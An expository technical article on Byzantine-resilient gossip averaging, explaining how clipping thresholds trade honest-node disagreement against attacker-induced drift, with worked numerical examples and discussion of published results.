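# The bias-variance trade-off in Byzantine-resilient decentralized averaging

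## Averaging over a network with dishonest members

In decentralized averaging, the computers in a network (nodes) find the mean of the numbers they hold by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central server. The numbers may be temperature readings, or the parameters of a machine-learning model that each node has trained on its own data. If every node follows the rules, repeatedly mixing their numbers with their neighbours' numbers brings all of them to the exact mean. Byzantine-resilient methods are for networks in which some nodes break the rules and may send anything. These methods limit how far a message can change a node's number. A loose limit lets honest nodes agree quickly, but it also lets dishonest nodes shift the value they agree on. In this literature, "variance" means the disagreement that remains among the honest nodes, and "bias" means the shift.

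### Why nodes average without a server

The obvious way to take a mean is for every member to send its number to a server, which averages them. Dimakis, Kar and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* why sensor networks often do without a server. Sensors typically run on batteries and communicate by radio, and on common hardware, transmitting data takes considerably more energy than processing it locally. If all readings go to one collecting point, traffic builds up near it, and the computation stops if that point fails. Wireless links also appear and disappear, so the network has to send more messages to repair its routes.

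The same complaint about a single point of failure recurs in newer work. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, want a network of voters to agree on a collective ranking without a central counter. The Borda rule orders candidates by their average position, so a network can count the votes by averaging vectors. For model training, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, also cite privacy, since the data stay where they are, and distance, since some devices can reach only those nearby.

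The task common to all this is the *average consensus problem*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of honest nodes, meaning those that follow the algorithm, and let honest node $i$ start with a value $x_i$, which may be one number or a long vector. Every honest node must find the honest average

$$\bar x_{\mathcal H} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H} x_i .$$

The values of dishonest nodes do not enter the target, since a node that can claim anything has no value that others could check.

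The problem can also be written as an optimisation. Give each honest node $i$ the loss $f_i(x)=\|x-x_i\|^2$, its squared distance from its own value, and look for the single $x$ that minimises the sum of these losses. The gradient of the sum is $2\sum_{i\in\mathcal H} (x-x_i)$, which vanishes only at the honest average, $x=\bar x_{\mathcal H}$. The worked example from here on has five honest nodes with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their losses add up to 10 at the mean, 0, and to 15 at $x=1$. Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, give their convergence guarantees for this case of a more general optimisation problem. In an earlier version of the same work, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) call it the base building block for all decentralized algorithms, and say that researchers were far from understanding it once dishonest nodes take part.

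### The gossip update and the speed of a network

Gossip averaging solves the problem among honest nodes by repeating one small step. In round $t$ each node compares its value with those of its neighbours and moves part of the way towards them:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_j^t - x_i^t).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$ (zero if there is no link), and $\eta$ is the communication step size. The weights are symmetric, $w_{ij}=w_{ji}$, so in each round the exchange between $i$ and $j$ changes their values by equal and opposite amounts. These changes cancel over the whole network, so the mean stays the same. In some versions, one random pair of neighbours updates at a time, and both move to the midpoint of their two values, which also preserves the mean.

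How fast the nodes converge depends on who has links to whom, and a matrix holds that information. The *Laplacian* $L$ has the entry $-w_{ij}$ for each pair of nodes and, on its diagonal, the total weight of each node's links. If $X^t$ stacks all the values, the update above is $X^{t+1}=(I-\eta L)X^t$. For a connected network the Laplacian has one eigenvalue equal to zero, which belongs to the state where everyone already agrees. The smallest of the others, $\mu_2$, is the *algebraic connectivity*. Its meaning is easiest to see in an inequality that holds for any values the nodes may have:

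$$\sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu_2 \sum_i \|x_i-\bar x\|^2 .$$

The right side is the spread of the nodes around their mean $\bar x$, and the left side is the part of that spread that appears as differences between linked nodes, which is all that gossip can act on. When $\mu_2$ is small, the nodes can be far from agreement even though each node's value is close to its neighbours' values.

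At one extreme in the worked example, all five nodes have links of weight 1 to one another. The ten squared differences across links then sum to 50, the spread is 10, and $\mu_2=5$. At the other extreme, the nodes stand in a line in the order −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, and each of the four links has a difference of 1. The sum falls to 4 while the spread is still 10, and $\mu_2$ is about 0.38.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, divide $\mu_2$ by the largest eigenvalue $\mu_{\max}$ to get the *spectral gap* $\gamma$. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 for the fully linked network with equal weights. One round of gossip multiplies the part of the values that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1-\eta\mu$. With $\eta=1/\mu_{\max}$ none of these factors is negative, and the largest, setting aside the mean itself, is $1-\gamma$.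 Among honest nodes, then, convergence is geometric:

$$\sum_i \|x_i^t-\bar x\|^2 \le (1-\gamma)^{2t}\sum_i\|x_i^0-\bar x\|^2 .$$

When all five members are linked to each other, they reach the mean in a single round. When they are linked in a line, $\gamma$ is about 0.106, so the squared distance to the mean shrinks by at least a fifth in every round, and the mean squared distance takes 24 rounds to fall from 2 to below 0.01.

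Averaging can be much slower on larger networks, such as the "dumbbell" that He and colleagues study, in which a single link joins two fully linked groups. They liken it to continents with dense connections inside and an undersea cable between them. Their dumbbell had a spectral gap, which they define as the fraction by which a round is guaranteed to shrink the distance to the mean, of 0.0154. Adding one random link between the groups raised it to 0.0286. On the bound above, this cuts the number of rounds needed to halve the distance to the mean from 45 to 24. Dimakis and colleagues report that when random pairs gossip, the number of messages grows in proportion to $n$ on a complete network of $n$ nodes, and to $n^2$ on a grid, which is a more realistic shape for sensors in a field. Information on a grid spreads like a random walk, which needs about $d^2$ steps to cover a distance $d$.

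### What a dishonest node can do

The standard threat model is deliberately pessimistic. A *Byzantine* node, named after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982, may send anything, including different values to different neighbours. It knows the whole system, including the data and algorithm of every honest node, and it colludes with the other Byzantine nodes. The honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours are Byzantine. The model also covers milder failures, such as a crashed sensor or a software fault. In the version used by He and colleagues, a Byzantine node cannot change an honest node's state or tamper with messages between honest neighbours. They do not consider a single attacker who creates many fake nodes.

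Plain gossip has no defence against even one such node. Suppose honest node $i$ has a Byzantine neighbour on a link of weight $w$, and the attacker wants $x_i$ to become some value $z$. The update is linear and the attacker knows every other term in it, so one subtraction and one division give the message to send:

$$m = x_i + \frac{1}{\eta w}\Big(z - x_i - \eta\sum_{k\in\mathcal H} w_{ik}(x_k-x_i)\Big).$$

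A Byzantine sixth node now joins the five fully linked nodes, with a link of weight 1 to each of them and $\eta=1/5$. The honest messages alone would put all five nodes at 0. If the attacker sends 498, 499, 500, 501 and 502 to the nodes that hold −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then after one round all five agree on exactly 100, a value the attacker chose.

The attacker also doesn't need to send absurd messages or be linked to every node. Suppose the five nodes form a line, and a Byzantine node at one end sends the same value, say 3, in every round. Its neighbour drifts towards 3 and pulls the next node along, and in the long run the whole line converges to 3. Gaucher and colleagues (2024) make the general point that under standard gossip, a single Byzantine node can drive all honest nodes to any position.

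It is tempting to measure the danger by the share of nodes that are dishonest, as one would if a server collected one message from each. In a network that share is close to useless, because a Byzantine node can send a different message along each of its links. One attacker with links to a thousand honest nodes makes up a tenth of a per cent of the network and stands beside every one of them. A thousand attackers behind a single link to a thousand honest nodes make up half of it, and have one honest neighbour between them. He and colleagues therefore count the weight of the links that Byzantine nodes hold into the honest part. For honest node $i$ the relevant quantity is

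$$b(i)=\sum_{j \text{ Byzantine}} w_{ij},$$

and the *Byzantine weight* $b$ is the largest $b(i)$ around any honest node. If all links have weight 1, $b$ is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. Links from one Byzantine node to another drop out altogether, since the attackers share all they know anyway.

Because $b$ is a maximum over honest nodes, it does not reflect how many of them the attackers reach. With unit weights, $b=1$ in both cases above, although the single attacker reaches a thousand honest nodes and the thousand attackers together reach only one. He et al. suspect, but do not prove, that an average over nodes could replace the worst case in their results. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) still bases a guarantee for model training on a cap on the total mixing weight of Byzantine neighbours.

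Who sets the weights also matters if attackers can inflate their own. The Metropolis-Hastings rule, a common choice, gives the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/(\max(d_i,d_j)+1)$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. If node $j$ is Byzantine, it may lie about $d_j$. Overstating it can only lower the weight, and understating it cannot raise the weight above $1/(d_i+1)$, which depends only on node $i$'s own number of neighbours.

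Resilience also depends on how well connected the honest nodes are once the Byzantine ones are removed, so the literature computes $\mu_2$ and $\gamma$ on the honest part of the network only. A line of five nodes with one Byzantine node shows why this matters. If the Byzantine node is at the end, the four honest nodes form a line with $\mu_2$ about 0.59. If it is in the middle, the honest nodes form two pairs connected only through the attacker, so $\mu_2$ is 0 and the pairs have no reliable way to exchange information. The number of attackers and $b$ are the same in both cases, so results on how much Byzantine weight averaging can tolerate compare $b$ with $\mu_2$. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) counts this dependence on the adversaries' positions as a limitation of such guarantees. The criticism is fair, since the positions aren't known in advance.

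### Disagreement, drift and total error

Since attackers can always do some damage, the useful question is how to measure it. Let $\bar x^t$ be the mean of the honest nodes' values after $t$ rounds, and $\bar x^0$ the honest average they started from. The *total error* is the mean squared distance of honest nodes from $\bar x^0$. Split each node's distance in two,

$$x_i^t-\bar x^0=(x_i^t-\bar x^t)+(\bar x^t-\bar x^0),$$

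then square and average over the honest nodes. The cross term is twice the inner product of $\bar x^t-\bar x^0$ with the average of $x_i^t-\bar x^t$, and that average is zero by the definition of a mean. What remains is exact, for any attack and any algorithm:

$$\underbrace{\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^t-\bar x^0\|^2}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^t-\bar x^t\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\|\bar x^t-\bar x^0\|^2}_{\text{squared drift}} .$$

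The drift starts at zero, so the total error is initially all disagreement. If all nodes are honest, gossip removes the disagreement and the drift stays at zero. With a Byzantine node present, a round can remove nearly all the disagreement and still increase the total error. The table shows the results of one round for the five fully linked nodes and their Byzantine neighbour, with $\eta=1/5$ as before and an initial total error of 2.

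| The Byzantine node sends | Honest values after the round | Disagreement | Drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to all | 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 to all | 1.4, 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.08 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 10 to all | 2.4, 2.2, 2, 1.8, 1.6 | 0.08 | 2 | 4.08 |
| 498 to 502, one each | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

By the identity, a round lowers the total error exactly when the disagreement it removes exceeds the increase in squared drift. Here, if the attacker sends the same value $m$ to everyone, the first round removes 1.92 of disagreement and adds $m^2/25$ of squared drift, so it lowers the total error as long as $m$ is within about 6.9 of zero. Resilient methods try to keep dishonest messages within some such limit, most often by clipping, which shortens any received difference longer than a set threshold.

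The words bias and variance come from statistics, where the mean squared error of an estimator is its variance plus its squared bias, and the variance is taken over random samples. The identity above has the same algebra, but its average runs over nodes and nothing in it is random. The nodes disagree from the start because they hold different values. (Picking an honest node at random and treating its value as the estimate recovers the textbook form.) *FedSharp* (2026), a method for training over noisy radio links, has a variance closer to the statistical one. Its variance comes from the random noise that each link adds to the models in transit, and averaging $q$ received models divides it by $q$. The bias grows with the weight that the rule for combining models gives to attackers, so accepting more messages lowers the noise but may let in more attackers. In that setting, a node that hears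 from $S$ senders, at most $b$ of them Byzantine, can safely average no more than $S-b$ models. The two trade-offs are related but concern different quantities, so results about one do not carry over to the other.

Disagreement is also easier for a node to detect than drift. A node can roughly estimate disagreement by comparing its value with its neighbours' values, allowing for the fact that some may be false. It cannot measure drift this way, because that would require knowing the honest average, which the nodes are trying to compute.

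In their 2025 paper, Gaucher and colleagues turn the idea of a useful round into a property of an algorithm. An algorithm is *$r$-robust* on a network, for some $r<1$, if it leaves the honest nodes with a total error of at most $r$ times their initial disagreement, whatever their starting values and whatever the Byzantine nodes send. In the table, the ratio is 0.54 for "5 to all" and 2.04 for "10 to all". A ratio below 1 in one row is not enough to show robustness, because the property has to hold against every attack. Plain gossip fails it for every $r$ as soon as one honest node has a Byzantine neighbour. If the honest nodes agree from the beginning, their initial disagreement is zero, so the total error afterwards must also be zero, and an $r$-robust algorithm must leave their values unchanged.

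The definition is lenient in another respect. Older work on *approximate consensus* requires the nodes to converge to a common value inside the convex hull of the honest starting values, that is, to a weighted average of them. With $f$ Byzantine nodes and vectors of $d$ numbers, repeated exchanges between neighbours need at least $(d+2)f+1$ nodes to achieve this. With one attacker, the minimum is four nodes for a single number and 1,000,003 for a model with a million parameters. Because $r$-robustness requires only a smaller average squared distance, Gaucher and colleagues can prove limits that do not depend on the dimension. In the older literature, "$r$-robust network" refers to a property of the network's links instead.

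Repeating an $r$-robust step does not guarantee progress, because the guarantee for each step is relative to the honest mean at the start of that step. After the second row of the table, the five nodes have mean 1 and disagreement 0.08. Suppose the attacker now sends 2 to all of them. The mean moves to 1.2 and the disagreement falls to 0.0032. The mean squared distance from the previous mean of 1 drops from 0.08 to about 0.043, so the second round looks successful on its own. But the total error, measured from the original honest average of 0, rises from 1.08 to about 1.44.

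## How the clipping threshold trades disagreement against drift

Clipping puts a ceiling on how far any one message can move a node. For a vector $z$ and a threshold $\tau\ge 0$,

$$\mathrm{Clip}(z;\tau)=z\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Clip}(0;\tau)=0 .$$

Clipping leaves a difference unchanged if its length is at most $\tau$. It scales a longer difference down to length $\tau$ and keeps its direction. With $\tau=2$, for example, the vector $(3,4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(1.2,1.6)$. If the nodes hold single numbers, clipping confines the difference to the interval from $-\tau$ to $\tau$.

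Each honest node then runs the gossip update on the clipped differences:

$$x_i^{t+1}=x_i^t+\eta\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(x_j^t-x_i^t;\tau).$$

The sum runs over all neighbours, including Byzantine ones. Except for how the step size enters, this update is the ClippedGossip algorithm of He and colleagues, which extends to networks a clipping method that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi published in 2021. The method is called self-centred because each node measures distance from its own value. It treats any neighbour farther away than $\tau$ as if it were exactly $\tau$ away. The update reduces to plain gossip when $\tau$ is infinite and leaves every node's value unchanged when $\tau=0$.

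A node could instead take a robust average, such as a median, of the values it receives. Gaucher and colleagues (2025) argue against this for networks with few links. A node's neighbours rarely represent the whole network, so even a good average of their values is a biased estimate of the network's mean when every node is honest. Summing the differences between the node's value and its neighbours' values avoids this problem, because the changes from exchanges between honest nodes can cancel in the mean.

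### Two errors in one node's update

Suppose node $i$ could ignore its Byzantine neighbours and clip nothing. It would then make the ordinary gossip step of the honest network. The clipped update differs from that ideal step by $\eta e_i$, where

$$e_i=\underbrace{\sum_{j\in\mathcal H} w_{ij}\big[\mathrm{Clip}(x_j-x_i;\tau)-(x_j-x_i)\big]}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(m_{ij}-x_i;\tau)}_{\text{push}}$$

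and $m_{ij}$ is the message that Byzantine node $j$ sends to $i$. The shortfall is what honest messages lose when clipping cuts them short. The push is what Byzantine messages still achieve after clipping. The triangle inequality turns this into a bound that Gaucher and colleagues use in 2025 to compare clipping rules:

$$\|e_i\|\le\sum_{j\in\mathcal H} w_{ij}\big(\|x_j-x_i\|-\tau\big)_+ + b(i)\,\tau ,$$

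where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces a negative number by zero.

If node $i$ raises $\tau$ slightly, it recovers that amount from every honest message still being clipped, but each Byzantine neighbour can also pull it that much further. So the bound falls while the clipped honest weight exceeds $b(i)$, and rises once that weight is smaller. In the worked example, all five honest nodes are linked and each has one Byzantine neighbour. The node at −2 differs from the other honest nodes by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its bound is 10 at $\tau=0$, then 7, 5, 4, 4 and 5 as $\tau$ goes from 1 to 5. The bound is lowest for $\tau$ between 3 and 4, where clipping cuts exactly one honest message. The node at 0 differs from the others by 1, 1, 2 and 2, and its bound is lowest at $\tau=2$. A node far from the others therefore has reason to use a larger threshold than a node in the middle.

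The bound is pessimistic because it adds the lengths of the parts removed by clipping and ignores their directions. At $\tau=1$, the node at 0 clips one unit from its difference with the neighbour at 2 and one unit from its difference with the neighbour at −2. These losses point in opposite directions and cancel, so the node's true shortfall is zero.

### Why only the push moves the mean

Plain gossip among honest nodes preserves their mean, because the two ends of each link move by equal and opposite amounts. Clipping keeps this property if every honest node uses the same threshold: reversing a vector reverses its clipped version, $\mathrm{Clip}(-z;\tau)=-\mathrm{Clip}(z;\tau)$, so the two moves still cancel however severely clipping has shortened them. Only the Byzantine links can then shift the mean:

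$$\bar x^{t+1}-\bar x^t=\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Clip}(m_{ij}-x_i;\tau).$$

No clipped message is longer than $\tau$, hence

$$\|\bar x^{t+1}-\bar x^t\|\;\le\;\frac{\eta\tau}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H} b(i)\;\le\;\eta\, b\,\tau .$$

The bound on how far the mean can shift in one round doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so it is the same for a million-parameter model as for a single number. The bound is also tight, because the mean moves by exactly $\eta b\tau$ when every honest node has Byzantine weight exactly $b$ and all the attackers push in the same direction.

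The middle expression contains the average Byzantine weight, whereas most guarantees contain the maximum. The thousand attackers that reach a thousand honest nodes through a single link can therefore move the mean by at most $\eta\tau/1000$ in a round, while the lone attacker linked to all thousand can move it by $\eta\tau$. So when all nodes share a threshold, the bound on drift depends on the average Byzantine weight rather than the maximum. He and colleagues suspected that the average might also replace the maximum in their own results, but this argument doesn't settle their conjecture because their algorithm gives each node its own threshold.

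The "dual approach" in the title of the 2026 paper by Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut gives another way to see the cancellation. One can write averaging as an optimisation problem in which every node has its own copy of $x$ and the copies at the two ends of each link must agree. Each of these constraints has a Lagrange multiplier, which is a running total of what has passed along the link. Ordinary gossip is gradient descent on these multipliers, because the gradient for a link is the difference between the values at its ends. A node's current value is its starting value plus the multipliers of its links, and each multiplier enters with opposite signs at the two ends. In the 2024 version of the work, Gaucher and colleagues show that clipping with a shared threshold amounts to capping the gradient on each link. The changes at the two ends of an honest link still cancel after clipping, but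 those on a Byzantine link may not, because the attacker doesn't have to make the opposite change.

The cancellation fails when the thresholds differ, even if every node is honest. Suppose two nodes hold 0 and 3, have thresholds of 3 and 1 respectively, and are joined by a link of weight 1. The first node rises by $3\eta$ and the second falls by only $\eta$, so their mean rises by $\eta$.

### One round by hand

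In the worked example, with links of weight 1 and $\eta=1/5$ as before, suppose each honest node's Byzantine neighbour always sends a value far above the node's own. The node clips the difference between the two values to $+\tau$, however large it is.

With $\tau=2$, the node at −2 has honest differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are clipped to 1, 2, 2 and 2. These sum to 7, and the attacker's push of 2 raises the total to 9. The node moves by a fifth of that, 1.8, to −0.2. For the node at −1, the clipped honest differences are −1, 1, 2 and 2. They sum to 4, or 6 with the push, so the node moves by 1.2 to 0.2. The honest differences cancel for the node at 0, so the push alone moves it to 0.4. For the nodes at 1 and 2, the clipped honest differences sum to −4 and −7. Adding the push gives −2 and −5, so these nodes end at 0.6 and 1.

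The new mean is $\eta b\tau=\tfrac15\cdot1\cdot2=0.4$. The distances from it are 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and their squares average 0.16. The squared drift is also 0.16, so the total error has fallen from 2 to 0.32. Other thresholds give the following results.

| $\tau$ | Honest values after one round | Disagreement | Squared drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
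| 1 | −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.376 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The total error is U-shaped because, as $\tau$ rises, the squared drift, $\tau^2/25$, grows slowly at first and then faster, while the disagreement falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The disagreement falls more slowly because clipping affects fewer links. It shortens the messages on all ten honest links while $\tau$ is below 1, on six above 1, on three above 2, and only on the link between −2 and 2 above 3. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 removes 1.28 of disagreement and adds 0.04 of squared drift, whereas raising it from 3 to 4 removes 0.016 and adds 0.28. The total error is lowest at $\tau\approx2.27$, where it is about 0.311. Past 4 no disagreement remains, so the total error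 equals the squared drift, which exceeds the starting error of 2 once $\tau$ is greater than about 7.1.

Even if the Byzantine neighbours did not attack, clipping too tightly would slow agreement. Any threshold of 4 or more would then put all five nodes at exactly 0 after one round, while $\tau=2$ would leave a disagreement of 0.16.

The steady upward push shifts the mean the most, but other attacks can cause a larger total error. Suppose the attackers instead push each node away from 0, moving nodes with negative values down and the others up. These pushes largely cancel in the mean, but they undo much of the mixing. The total error after one round is then 1.048 for $\tau=1$, 0.576 for $\tau=2$, 0.472 for $\tau=3$ and 0.64 for $\tau=4$. The error still falls and then rises as $\tau$ grows, but its minimum has moved to $\tau=3$. At that threshold the drift is only 0.12, so nearly all of the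 remaining error is disagreement. Because the best threshold depends on the attack, a node that knows only $b$ can't choose it from a table like the one above.

### What a smaller threshold does and does not do

Under the upward push, clipping harder raises the variance and lowers the bias. As $\tau$ falls from 4 to 1, the disagreement rises from 0 to 0.72 and the squared drift falls from 0.64 to 0.04, because a smaller threshold limits the liars' influence but also slows the mixing. Readers may expect the opposite because clipping noisy gradients in model training reduces the variance of the estimate but adds some bias. That variance is random noise, whereas only communication can remove disagreement.

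Clipping harder can reduce disagreement when attackers are pulling the honest nodes apart, because it weakens their pull. Under the splitting attack, the disagreement after one round falls from about 0.61 at $\tau=4$ to 0.46 at $\tau=3$. It rises again to 0.57 at $\tau=2$, because the shortfall on honest messages now outweighs the gain from weakening the attackers.

A node reduces disagreement but increases drift when it lets more influence through, whether by using a larger threshold, a larger step size, or more rounds of averaging. Gaucher and colleagues (2025) control this trade-off with the step size. In their guarantee for a single round, a larger $\eta$ lowers the bound on the remaining disagreement and raises the bound on the squared drift. Gaucher and colleagues (2024) use the threshold instead. Their rule stops the algorithm by setting the threshold to zero once further agreement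 would add too much drift.

The two controls are not interchangeable, however. Because the drift bound contains the product $\eta\tau$, halving the step and doubling the threshold leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, $\eta=1/5$ with $\tau=2$ and $\eta=1/10$ with $\tau=4$ both produce a drift of 0.4 under the upward push. The remaining disagreement is 0.16 in the former case and 0.5 in the latter. To see why, look at what a single honest link of weight 1 transfers when the difference across it has length $d$:

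$$\eta\,\min(d,\tau)=\min(\eta d,\ \eta\tau).$$

An attacker on a link can shift the receiving node by at most $\eta\tau$. For a fixed value of this product, honest messages have more effect when $\eta$ is larger, because a small step shortens every honest message while a small threshold shortens only the long ones. Given a limit on drift, it therefore makes sense to use the largest step size that keeps gossip stable and to set $\tau$ to meet the limit.

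### Why the threshold has to change from round to round

A threshold of 2 is nearly ideal for the values −2 to 2 under the upward push, but only because it is about half the largest difference. The next table keeps $\tau=2$, $\eta=1/5$ and the same attack, but multiplies or divides the starting values by ten.

| Starting values | Total error before | Total error after one round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
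| −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | 200 | 169.44 | 0.85 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 |

When the nodes are far apart, a threshold of 2 is so tight that the round achieves little. When they are close together, clipping leaves every honest message unchanged, and all five nodes would meet at 0 without the push. But the push is still 0.4, and it makes the total error eight times what it was. Averaging moves the nodes from the upper rows towards the lower ones, because their differences shrink as they converge while the permitted push does not. So a fixed threshold that is sensible in an early round increases the total error in a late one.

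No fixed threshold $\tau>0$ makes the algorithm $r$-robust, because an $r$-robust algorithm must not move honest nodes that already agree, and a Byzantine neighbour on a link of weight $w$ can still move an honest node by $\eta w\tau$. Gaucher and colleagues therefore noted in 2025 that the clipping threshold has to adapt to the differences a node receives. If $\tau$ shrinks in proportion to those differences, the ratio in the last column stays at 0.16 at every scale.

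He and colleagues built this scaling into their analysis. Without the randomness that arises in model training, and with the weights written as above, their threshold for node $i$ is

$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{b(i)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal H} w_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2}\,.$$

The clipping threshold minimizes an error bound for a single node. Clipping shortens an honest message of length $d$ by $(d-\tau)_+$, which is at most $d^2/\tau$. If $A$ is the weighted sum of the squared honest differences, clipping honest messages adds at most $A/\tau$ to the error, and Byzantine messages with total weight $b(i)$ add at most $b(i)\tau$. The sum of these two terms is smallest at $\tau=\sqrt{A/b(i)}$, where they are equal. The threshold therefore halves if all honest differences halve or if the Byzantine weight quadruples.

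Replacing $(d-\tau)_+$ by $d^2/\tau$ overstates the shortfall, so the resulting threshold is larger than necessary. In the worked example, it is about 5.5 for the node at −2, where the sharper bound gives 3 to 4, and about 3.2 for the node at 0, where the sharper bound gives 2. Each of these larger thresholds exceeds every honest difference its node receives, so neither node clips any honest message, but the attacker's clipped difference can be as large as the threshold.

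A more serious difficulty is that the sum includes only honest neighbours. To compute its threshold, a node would have to know which of its neighbours are honest, and it could then ignore the others instead of clipping. Gaucher and colleagues (2024) raise this objection and add that He and colleagues used a rule of thumb in their experiments that their own theory does not cover.

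## One threshold for the whole network

In the 2024 version of their work, Gaucher and colleagues propose replacing He and colleagues' threshold with a single one shared by all honest nodes. Only Byzantine links can then cause drift, so the nodes can keep a running bound on the drift so far. The *Global Clipping Rule* uses that bound to cap the threshold in each round. When no positive threshold is safe, the rule sets $\tau$ to zero and averaging stops.

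### The rule term by term

Give every link weight 1, and write $d_{ij}=\|x_i^t-x_j^t\|$ for the difference across an honest link, meaning a link between two honest nodes. Let $B$ be the number of links between honest and Byzantine nodes. One round can move the honest mean by at most $\eta B\tau/|\mathcal H|$, so the drift after rounds $0$ to $t$ is at most

$$D^t=\frac{\eta B}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{s=0}^{t}\tau^s ,$$

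where $\tau^s$ is the threshold in round $s$. In round $t$ the nodes must either set $\tau^t=0$ or choose a threshold for which

$$\sum_{\text{clipped honest links}} d_{ij}\;\ge\;\Delta_\infty\sum_{\text{all honest links}} d_{ij}\;+\;B\,D^t .$$

The left side sums the honest differences longer than $\tau^t$. On the right, $\Delta_\infty$ depends only on which nodes are linked, and its product with the sum of all honest differences bounds the harm attackers can do by pulling honest nodes apart. The term $B\,D^t$ bounds the harm they can do by moving the mean.

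A larger threshold clips fewer links, which lowers the left side, and slightly raises $D^t$. The rule therefore sets an upper limit on the threshold. This limit tightens over time because $D^t$ never falls, while the differences between honest nodes shrink as their values get closer. Once the rule allows only $\tau=0$, the values stop changing, so the threshold stays at zero.

### How far attackers can spread the honest nodes

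In each round, the attackers push every honest node in some direction. The part of the push common to all nodes moves the mean, while the rest drives the nodes apart and honest exchanges have to undo it. Suppose the honest nodes cancelled that remainder exactly by transfers across their own links, choosing the transfers with the smallest sum of squares. $\Delta_\infty$ is the largest transfer any single link might have to carry under the worst attack, as a multiple of $\tau$.

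On a complete network, the transfer across a link is the difference between the pushes at its two ends, divided by the number of honest nodes. With five honest nodes and one Byzantine neighbour each, the worst case is a push of $+\tau$ at one end and $-\tau$ at the other, so $\Delta_\infty=2/5=0.4$. If the same five nodes form a line, attackers can push the two at one end up by $\tau$ and the other three down by $\tau$. The mean push is then $-\tau/5$, and the first two nodes are each pushed $1.2\tau$ above it. Their combined excess of $2.4\tau$ must cross the single link between the two groups, so $\Delta_\infty=2.4$.

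The guarantee below requires $\Delta_\infty<1$. For a complete network in which each honest node has $b$ Byzantine neighbours, Gaucher and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_\infty\le\frac{2b}{|\mathcal H|}\sqrt{\min(d,\,|\mathcal H|\,b)},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. They conclude that the dimension matters a good deal: $|\mathcal H|>2b\sqrt d$ is enough for short vectors, but long ones need $|\mathcal H|>4b^3$. With three Byzantine neighbours per node, that is more than 108 honest nodes. The square root comes from bounding each coordinate separately, however, and it is unnecessary. A push from $b$ neighbours has length at most $b\tau$ in any dimension, so by the triangle inequality two pushes differ by at most $2b\tau$. Hence $\Delta_\infty=2b/|\mathcal H|$ for vectors of any length, and seven honest nodes are enough in the same case.

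### Why the total error cannot rise

Suppose $\Delta_\infty<1$, the thresholds satisfy the rule, and the step size is at most

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{\big(1+|\mathcal E_{\mathcal H}|(1-\Delta_\infty)\big)\,\mu_{\max}},$$

where $|\mathcal E_{\mathcal H}|$ is the number of honest links and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest network. Then, whatever the Byzantine nodes send,

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^{t+1}-\bar x^0\|^2\;\le\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i^t-\bar x^0\|^2-\eta\sum_{\text{unclipped honest links}}\|x_i^t-x_j^t\|^2 .$$

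The distances on both sides run to $\bar x^0$, the honest average at the very start. Repeating an $r$-robust step gives no such guarantee.

The dual view of gossip helps to explain the guarantee. In this view, each link keeps a running total of what has passed along it, and the *dual problem* is to find the totals that minimize the sum of the squared values, which happens when all values are equal. Gossip with a shared threshold is clipped gradient descent on this problem. Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Optimization*, describe controlling these totals as a way to limit how much neighbours influence one another. Setting a link's threshold to zero amounts to deleting the link, and setting it to infinity leaves the link alone, so someone who knew which nodes were attackers could recover perfect honest gossip by choosing a threshold for each link. The dual view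 also covers losses other than squared distance, although the gradients are then harder to compute. The 2024 version leaves convergence for general convex losses as an open problem.

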